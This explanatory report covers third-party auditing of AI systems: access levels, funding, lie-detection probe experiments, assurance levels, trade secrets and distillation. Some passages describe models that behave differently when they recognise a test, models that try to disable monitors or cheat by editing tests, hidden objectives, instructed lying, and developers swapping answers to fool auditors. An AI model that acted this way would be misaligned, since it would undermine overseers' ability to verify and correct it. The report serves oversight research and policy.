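# Barriers to third-party AI auditing: proprietary models, data sharing and safeguards

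## What outside auditors ask for and who holds it

In third-party AI auditing, an outside body checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated claims or standards. This auditor did not build or buy the system and does not sell it. Accountants do comparable work on company books, and testing laboratories do it for consumer goods, but AI auditors have more trouble getting what they need. The models, the data, the test results and the people who ran the tests are nearly all inside the developing company, which treats most of this as confidential and can usually refuse requests to see it. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), published by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reports that commenters named this lack of access as one of the chief barriers when the agency asked the public about AI accountability.

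### What counts as a third-party audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to sort audits, which is by who does the checking. A company performs a first-party audit when it examines its own product, as in internal safety testing. A customer performs a second-party audit when it checks, or hires someone to check, whether a product meets the contract. An example is a city testing for bias in face-recognition software it has bought. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body that gets involved specifically to audit, typically against standards fixed beforehand.

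Raji and colleagues note that people disagree about audits by consultants whom the audited company pays. Some would call these third-party audits, while others would deny that they are external oversight at all. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who picks the systems and the questions, who controls what is released, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same client.

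Bogen compares two audits of hiring software, each paid for by the company being audited. HireVue, which sold automated assessments of job interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report but made readers accept a legal agreement first, and the report did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced the wording. A second vendor, pymetrics, paid academics through a research grant to their university before they delivered any results. The contract barred pymetrics from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. The researchers published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget, so readers could see what pymetrics had paid for, though other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest.

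Journalists, academics and campaigners often test AI products without the maker's help, and their record is good. The Gender Shades study measured how often commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the gender of people with different skin tones, and its researchers credit it with pushing three major providers to shrink the gaps substantially. Raji and colleagues point out that such work is not conventionally considered auditing. The company has little chance to soften the findings, but the testers see only what a customer sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes "deep, secure access to non-public information" part of its definition of an audit of a leading AI developer.

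### The materials

An auditor can have one of three levels of access to the model itself, each including the one before. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, or the unedited reasoning that many models write out before they answer. White-box access lets the auditor inspect, or run computations on, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input).

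Much of what an auditor wants is outside the model, including training data, source code, logs and organisational documents. Brundage and colleagues call access to this material "outside-the-box" access.

| What the auditor asks for | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Black-box access | How does the system respond to inputs that the auditor chooses? |
| Grey-box access | How close was the model to a different answer, and does its reasoning fit the answer it gave? |
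| White-box access | Is there something inside the model that its outputs do not reveal? |
| Versions without safeguards | What could the model do if the filters and refusals failed? |
| Training data | What did the model learn from, and had it already seen the test questions? |
| Test data, with prompts, scoring rules and transcripts | Did the company's tests measure what the company says they measured? |
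| User logs | What does the system do in real use? |
| Documentation | Which system is the company describing, and with which safeguards? |
| Internal records: incident reports, monitoring data, decision minutes, staff messages | What did the company know, when, and what did it decide? |
| Staff interviews | Do people follow the written procedure? |
| Compute and time | Can the auditor run enough tests, and repeat them, to trust the result? |

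Auditors disagree about which rows matter most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, puts interviews first. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. His point is that an auditor who does not know which team ran a test, or what the team calls it, will not find it in an archive.

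The seemingly administrative matters in the last row spoil a good deal of work. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators (auditors who mainly test models) face strict query limits, companies that swap in a weaker model under heavy load without telling anyone, and updates during a test that invalidate earlier results. Evaluators seldom got more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days. As of January 2026, most had only black-box access. Pilots with METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, went deeper. Even these, as far as Brundage and colleagues knew, gave the evaluators only tests through the ordinary programming interface, some non-public documents, the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview.

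### Who the auditors are, who pays and who decides

A California State Assembly bill analysis defines "AI auditor" broadly enough to cover "a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation".

Small specialist organisations, many of them non-profits, do most of the private auditing of the most advanced models. METR studies dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research studies deception by models, SecureBio studies biological risks, and Transluce works on methods for looking inside models. Governments also run institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and both have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialist field employs a few hundred people full time, and that METR has between 21 and 50. The UK institute alone reports more than 100 technical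 staff and £66 million a year in funding.

Professional assurance firms have long experience certifying ordinary information security, and leading AI developers already hire them for that. Protecting model weights from theft and testing models against deliberate manipulation are much newer specialties. Academics may work under contract with the company they audit, as the pymetrics researchers did, or without a contract, like the Gender Shades researchers. Journalists nearly always work from outside the company.

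Government institutes are publicly funded, while private organisations rely mostly on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that a months-long audit that also examines company practices costs $1 million or more. They see a risk of rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, and suggest that insurers or a fund run by a regulator might pay instead. They do not recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

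An auditor that refuses a company's money is still not independent, because the company controls access. The company sets the terms in a confidential contract and can decline to renew it. An evaluator that wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if a foundation pays its staff. METR has worked on such terms, and Bogen reports that it has asked people not to regard its joint evaluations with AI companies as meaningful oversight.

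Courts and regulators can require a company to accept an outside audit and hand over information. The US Department of Justice's 2022 settlement with Meta over discriminatory housing advertisements required an outside reviewer. Meta could propose one, but the government could object and ask the court to choose another. The settlement also listed the information Meta had to hand over and let both sides bring disputes to the court. Few audits of AI systems have comparable legal backing.

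### One claim and the records behind it

In a hypothetical example of a common type of claim, a company announces a model and says that, before any employee used it, the company tested whether the model would try to evade its monitoring and found that it did not. This would be reassuring only if the company actually ran the test before employees received the model, used the same version they received, and chose a test that could have detected attempts at evasion.

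The dates are the easiest part to check. Test logs are timestamped, and so are the records of when staff accounts first gained access to the model. If engineers had the model on 3 March and the test ran on 19 March, the claim is false however well the model did. Checking the version takes more work, because developers save many snapshots of a model, known as checkpoints, as they train it, and may continue training after a test. The auditor needs records of which checkpoint came from which to tell whether the engineers got the checkpoint in the test log or a later one trained from it.

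To judge the quality of the test, the auditor reads the prompts, the scoring rules and every transcript, including those from runs that the company left out of its summary, and then reruns a sample. Grey-box access is useful here because a model may behave well only because it recognises the test, and its written reasoning may show this. But reading the reasoning is becoming a weaker check. Krywko describes work published by Transluce in August 2026, in which researchers kept the task the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did.

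Internal records cover what happened around the test. A release checklist or meeting minutes can show whether anyone with the power to stop the launch saw the result in time. Monitoring data from the following weeks may show that the model tried to switch off a monitor, in which case the company's statement would be literally true but offer no reassurance. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says that, beyond a clean test, a developer should be able to state with confidence that training did not reward subversion, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would have noticed subversive reasoning.

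The claim is much easier to refute than to confirm. One dated log entry can disprove it, but to confirm it, the auditor must believe that the records are complete and that no other team was already running an earlier copy. Brundage and colleagues think that after an audit lasting months, with grey-box access, internal documents and interviews, the auditor could report that they had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its own release procedure. The auditor would still be assuming that the samples were typical and that the company was not actively deceiving them.

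Testing the public product cannot replace any of these records. The public gets a later version of the model, perhaps with further training and with filters that the internal version lacked. If a tester gets the released model to evade a monitor, that is a reason to doubt the company's earlier test, but it does not show that the company skipped it. If the tester fails, that is not evidence about the version engineers were using months earlier. The internal version may have had tools and permissions that no customer gets, and some models are never released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises a similar problem for outsiders who receive the final version shortly before release. It argues that tests at that stage could not have caught recent incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because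 the problems arose much earlier in development.

### Access in December 2026

Access remains mostly voluntary, and companies negotiate it case by case. Illinois is an exception, having enacted the first US state law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers in July 2026 (MLex, 2026). Six companies have promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

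Companies are nevertheless offering more. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from within the company. Within three weeks, one of them, Apollo Research, complained publicly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had cut the scope of the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

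## How much access an audit needs

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. An auditor may be able to find out whether a hiring model favours men just by sending it many applications and counting the results, but may have to look inside a chatbot to find out whether it is lying or whether its developer has swapped the answers. Researchers argued about this in general terms for years, and measurements that compare levels of access are recent and cover only a few tasks.

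### Two arguments from 2024

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who only send inputs and read outputs miss too much. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading systems had little more access than that. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

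A major objection to black-box testing, in which auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary tests can therefore miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger). Black-box testers also cannot study a system's parts separately, for example to tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

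With white-box access, an auditor can also search for harmful inputs automatically, using gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, giving it a short round of extra training, which can bring out a dangerous ability that the model has but does not normally show. Both methods are possible under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

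Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, looked for the least access that would allow a meaningful audit. They compared access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Very different models can come from the same data, procedure or architecture, so an auditor can't determine from any of these how a particular model behaves.

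Details of a system's design can reveal bad decisions. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula might have asked about it sooner. But only the finished model gives direct evidence of what the system does, and black-box access is the weakest way to examine it. Cen and Alur therefore call black-box access the necessary minimum. It is also cheap, reveals little about how the model works, and lets auditors use the same test on many models.

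These positions are more compatible than they sound. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Their main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns outcomes, chiefly how often a tool selects people from different groups, and an auditor can estimate those rates by sampling. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare or hidden failures, which a sample will probably miss.

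### What more queries can settle

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which makes it possible to work out how much evidence is enough. Suppose the law allows a gap of at most η between the rates at which a system *f* selects two groups. Define

g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η.

The system complies if g(f) is zero or less. The auditor has to presume either compliance or a violation until the evidence overturns that presumption. The company does best by handing over as little data as possible if the auditor presumes compliance, but has a reason to supply enough data to clear itself if the auditor presumes a violation.

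The rules for Local Law 144 require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not specify what the auditor should presume. This is a defect because a significance test can only reject a presumption, not confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance and the hiring tool is fair, more data from the employer will not normally produce a significant result.

A worked example shows how much the number of queries matters. Suppose a hiring model recommends about half of all applicants, and an auditor submits *n* applications from each of two groups. The standard error of the measured gap, which is its typical error from the luck of the sample, is

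√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = √(0.5 / n).

With 50 applications per group, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.10, and with 5,000 it is 0.01. The auditor needs a hundred times as many queries to be ten times as precise. If the law allows a gap of 0.05 and the auditor measures 0.12 with 50 applications per group, the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to 0.32 (two standard errors above the measurement), so neither side can prove its case. With 5,000 per group, the same measurement means the true gap is probably between 0.10 and 0.14, which is a clear violation.

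This matters for one proposed safeguard, a cap on the number of queries in a black-box audit. In *Auditing AI*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest that a cap might be appropriate because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. A cap of 100 queries would have left the auditor in the example unable to reach a conclusion.

### Measuring the trade-off

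Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far one resource can replace another. They varied access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute. By compute they mean the size of the auditor's own detection model, which they call a probe. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task and the property to measure, such as the gap between two groups.
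2. Choose a score for the auditor's performance, such as the average error of the estimate.
3. Design a probe that takes in whatever the auditor can see and estimates the property. The researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer and test it on others.
4. List the resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test a probe for every combination of amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a poor design does not make a resource look useless.
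7. Draw level curves, which connect combinations with the same score, much as contour lines on a map connect points of the same height.

If a level curve connects a point with much data and little access to one with little data and much access, more data can make up for less access. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit. The method is for researchers, since they need to have every level of access and know the right answers in advance. They can then tell auditors and regulators what to ask for.

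The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for treating two groups differently and penalising others for it, to get a wide range of fairness gaps. Each probe received a classifier's responses to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and estimated the classifier's gap. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

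A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information an auditor needs to measure it. Access to the model's internals helped most when a small probe had to handle many queries, but some of those probes had layers only one or two neurons wide and could barely process their input.

A dishonest developer could make a biased model look fair by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and tested the probes on held-out classifiers and queries.

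They evaluated the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that the probe always ranks the pair correctly.

Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no output stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. A "yes" does not show which input produced it, so a probe would have had to learn the classifier itself to do better. Access to the raw score behind the yes-or-no output added 0.08 on average. Access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and keeps information that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100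 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder swap, using the nearest input with the opposite answer. These inputs tended to have raw scores close to zero, so access to the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection. A more determined developer might also forge the internal activations. They expect this to be harder than changing a single answer, but they did not test it, since the activations in their experiment were always genuine, though computed on the wrong input.

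**Lies.** The last case study used four open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model had to say whether a statement was true, after an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are the average AUROCs that Goyal and colleagues report for their largest probe:

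| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All of these and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one of the model's hidden layers helped more than a thirtyfold increase in data. An auditor with 100 transcripts and that layer scored 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. The second auditor still needed word probabilities, which count as grey-box access. Deeper layers added little, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method with no hidden layers of its own, did about as well as the best probes.

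Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With 3,000 transcripts, a small probe that read only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, more transcripts could also make up for the lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator that set an access requirement after testing one model could easily get it wrong for another.

The high scores also did not carry over to other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the trained probes on models that denied knowing an answer when the user stated a harmful purpose, models that picked a wrong answer under similar pressure, and models that misdescribed their own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately wrong answers, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. For both models, detection of these answers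 was worse with access to hidden layers than with word probabilities alone. When the probe had access to hidden layers, more training data lowered its average score on new kinds of lie.

The probes may partly have learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie, which is easier than recognising a lie. On Llama, the score fell least for the lies about character, where the model had sometimes also been told to lie. An auditor looking for spontaneous deception should therefore expect a score closer to 0.67 than to 0.98. Even a good detector can be hard to use if lies are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie and the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, it raises about 20 false alarms for every lie.

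The study tested no closed commercial models. Its fairness and manipulation tests used tiny classifiers with five input numbers each, and its language-model test used benchmark transcripts of open-weight models. Each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could do with the same resources, because someone may design a better probe. A low score for black-box access is therefore weaker evidence than a high score for white-box access. Probe size is also a narrow measure of compute, because it leaves out the compute that real evaluators need to run the audited model through long tests.

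Still, the results are useful in negotiating access. A company that refuses to reveal internals, usually to protect trade secrets, could reasonably offer many more queries instead for a fairness audit. Extra queries would do little for an auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers and suspects the company of swapping them.

An earlier experiment came closer to a real investigation. In a 2025 auditing game cited by Goyal and colleagues, Samuel Marks and colleagues had auditors try to uncover a language model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team with only API access (queries through the ordinary programming interface) did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but it is only one game. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result does not show which mattered more.

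### Information and time

Experiments of this kind leave out much of what auditors ask for, such as documents and enough time to use them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes access along three dimensions: the model, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal test results and its safety measures. For each of these, a company can disclose a little, a substantial amount or nearly everything. On internal tests, for instance, it might only assert that its results agree with the evaluator's, describe its methods, or hand over full reports and transcripts.

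They combine these dimensions into three access levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. Their version of black-box access is generous: it includes the model's unedited reasoning, snapshots from training, and versions without refusals or filters.
- AL2 adds word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. The company also explains in detail how it ran its internal tests. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the one before.
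- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, the safety filters themselves, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. The 20 days come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. In 2025, the evaluators who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed.

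Charnock and colleagues argue that the dimensions do not appear to be substitutes. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator has the full dataset. This can be reconciled with the finding that auditors can sometimes trade access for data, because Charnock and colleagues are writing about dangerous capabilities and hidden faults, while the clearest case for a trade is a fairness gap, which auditors can see directly in the outputs. They also allow for partial trades, since word probabilities make results less noisy and so let an evaluator with little time manage with fewer samples.

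They consider AL2 clearly within reach of the leading companies. However, they had to rely on public information about what companies provide, and they matched their levels to the EU code based on their own interpretation. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### What an auditor can conclude

Even deep access to a model does not by itself tell an auditor much about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the overall risk. An auditor might find the main public chatbot well controlled while an internal research model has far wider permissions. The company might connect the chatbot to a new tool after the audit, or combine components that are safe separately but not together. It might also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly.

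Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions:

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, word scores and a few internal documents; weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no dangerous capability; policies and documents show no glaring gaps | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems |
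| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records and interviews; months | The company's tests are reproducible; it followed its release rules in the cases examined; it did not cherry-pick those results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything; years | There were no undisclosed large training runs; most concealment would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
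| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams; continuous | The company is complying, even if it is assumed to be trying to deceive | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Assurance levels (AALs) are different from access levels (ALs). An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model for five weeks and still know very little about the company's other models. Findings also go out of date, especially at AAL-1, where a conclusion about one version may not hold for the next.

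Consider again a company's claim that it tested a model before any employee used it. At AAL-1, the auditor can test the model but largely has to take the company's word for the dates. At AAL-2, they can compare samples of the test logs with the release records. At AAL-3, they can also look for earlier copies the company did not mention. At AAL-4, they no longer have to assume the logs are genuine.

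Brundage and colleagues based the levels in the table on practice in other industries and on expert judgement. They did not measure how many planted faults auditors at each level could find. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They estimate that an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

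## Trade secrets and fear of competitors

Most of the information that would let an auditor reach a firmer conclusion would also be useful to a competitor. A company can therefore refuse access without arguing against the audit itself. Whether the refusal is reasonable depends on what a competitor could do with the information and how likely a competitor is to get it.

### What a rival could use

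A model's weights are the finished product, so a rival with a copy could run the model or train it further without having paid to develop it. But an auditor can run computations on a model without taking a copy, so weight theft is mainly a security problem.

Training data and methods are harder to protect, because an auditor may have to read about them and will remember some of it. A rival can use a list of data sources to decide what to buy or collect. Knowing the mixture (the proportions of computer code, scientific papers, web pages and so on) saves the rival many trial runs. Training methods include the order of the stages, the tasks given to the model, and how the company rewards good answers. A rival that learns which methods failed can also avoid repeating them.

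Published cost figures from two companies give a rough idea of what this knowledge is worth. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that its small language model Granite 3 8B cost $10 million. Data processing took $4 million, the search for good training settings $2 million, the final training run $2 million, and later training and experiments another $2 million. A rival that had the processed data and the settings could have saved up to $6 million. A rival of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, would have saved less, because Writer spent about $6 million on compute and only around $1.5 million on research and development.

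A rival that learned a model's architecture could copy a design that is cheaper to run. Compute figures would help it work out why its own model is worse. If the better model used no more compute, its developer probably has a better method or better data. A rival that learns of an unreleased capability, even without any technical detail, can commit staff and chips to the same goal knowing that it is achievable.

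### The legal test

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers nearly any business, scientific or technical information, including formulas, methods, code and compilations. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, splits the test into three parts:

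1. The information is actually secret. Others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has almost the same test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A combination of parts can be secret even if each part is public, so a data mixture could qualify even if anyone can download every dataset in it.

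Neither law requires registration, so, unlike with a patent, nobody examines a claimed trade secret unless a dispute reaches a court. Neither law stops an owner from showing its own secret to an auditor. A company that says it cannot share something because it is a trade secret has usually chosen not to share it, unless the secret belongs to someone else, such as a publisher that licensed its archive on confidential terms.

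### What a confidentiality agreement leaves uncovered

A trade secret does not lose its protection just because a company shares it with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. One auditor's knowledge does not make the information generally known, and the agreement is one of the reasonable measures the owner has to take to protect it. If the auditor passes the secret on, the company can sue. Misappropriation includes revealing a trade secret in breach of a duty to keep it, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US statutes. Sharing the same document without a duty of confidence would be much riskier, because a court might decide that the company had not protected the secret.

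Still, a lawsuit comes after the damage. Once a method is on the internet, it is no longer secret, and a court cannot make competitors forget it. Damages may not cover the loss either, because many evaluators are small non-profits that could never pay for the commercial harm a serious leak might do to a leading developer.

Auditors who also serve rivals, or later join one, are a subtler risk. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts an employee has memorised can still be trade secrets, as distinct from the employee's personal skills. An auditor's contract can similarly restrict the use of memorised facts, but a breach would be hard to prove. An auditor who has read that a method failed at one company may steer a new employer away from it without mentioning the first company or even realising that they are drawing on what they read. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods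 for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a stricter agreement.

Published findings can also reveal a company's methods. Suppose an auditor reports that a model cheats at programming because, in training, the company rewarded it for passing tests it could edit. Customers need to know about the cheating, but rivals who read the report also learn how the company trains its model to program, and one mistake to avoid. If the company approved the report, rivals may legally use what they infer from it, since US law permits reverse engineering and independent discovery.

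### Learning from outputs

NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) recommends programming interfaces as a way to reduce the risk to trade secrets, because the researcher never handles the system itself. But outputs have commercial value too, because a developer can train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation.

For each next word, the student gives every possible word *w* a probability q(w). If the developer has only the teacher's text, training makes the student more likely to choose the word *w\** that the teacher chose, by reducing

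−log q(w\*).

If the developer also has the teacher's probabilities p(w), it can reduce

−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where the sum runs over all possible words. The student then also learns which other words the teacher considered and how seriously. Each answer teaches it more, so grey-box access is worth more to a copier than the same number of plain answers. The teacher's written reasoning is valuable for a similar reason, because it gives the student the steps as well as the result.

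"Extraction" often means distillation, but it can also mean recovering facts about the model itself. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The number *d* is the model's width, part of its architecture. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a width of 8,000, each answer comes with 100,000 scores, but these can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Anyone who collects somewhat more than 8,000 complete sets of scores can calculate the width with ordinary linear algebra. An audit with 10,000 queries would be enough if the company returned every score. This would not reconstruct the model, and the company could make the width much harder to calculate by returning only the scores the auditor needs.

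Distillation happens on a far larger scale. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege, for example, that Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They describe fake accounts and resellers that strip out identifying information. They also describe prompts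 that ask a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, which can expose reasoning the provider meant to hide. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web. Chinese officials had already responded to the general complaint at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official quoted in the Reuters story *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

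Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the US agencies themselves recognise distillation as legitimate and useful in research. It is also not illegal. The dispute is over permission and concealment. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems, and the agencies allege that the accused companies used false accounts to evade such limits. Trade secret law fits the case imperfectly, because a provider sells its ordinary outputs to the public and reverse engineering is lawful, although lying to obtain a secret is not.

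People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

These campaigns are much larger than most audits. The 10,000 queries in the fairness example are less than a thousandth of the exchanges Anthropic counted. But small collections can be useful for training a model. Reuters describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. An auditor could easily collect that many answers. A cap on queries low enough to prevent this would ruin many audits, so it makes more sense to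 control what the auditor may keep and use.

Defences against distillation can also spoil audits. The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. That exception helps only researchers the provider recognises. A journalist or academic who sends thousands of queries without the provider's cooperation may look like a distiller and receive altered answers. With black-box access, they would have little chance of noticing the changes and could publish false findings about the model.

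### What companies decline to disclose even in summary

In the transparency index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what the companies had disclosed, mostly about their flagship models as of May 2025. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because 55 of the indicators were new, others had become stricter, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

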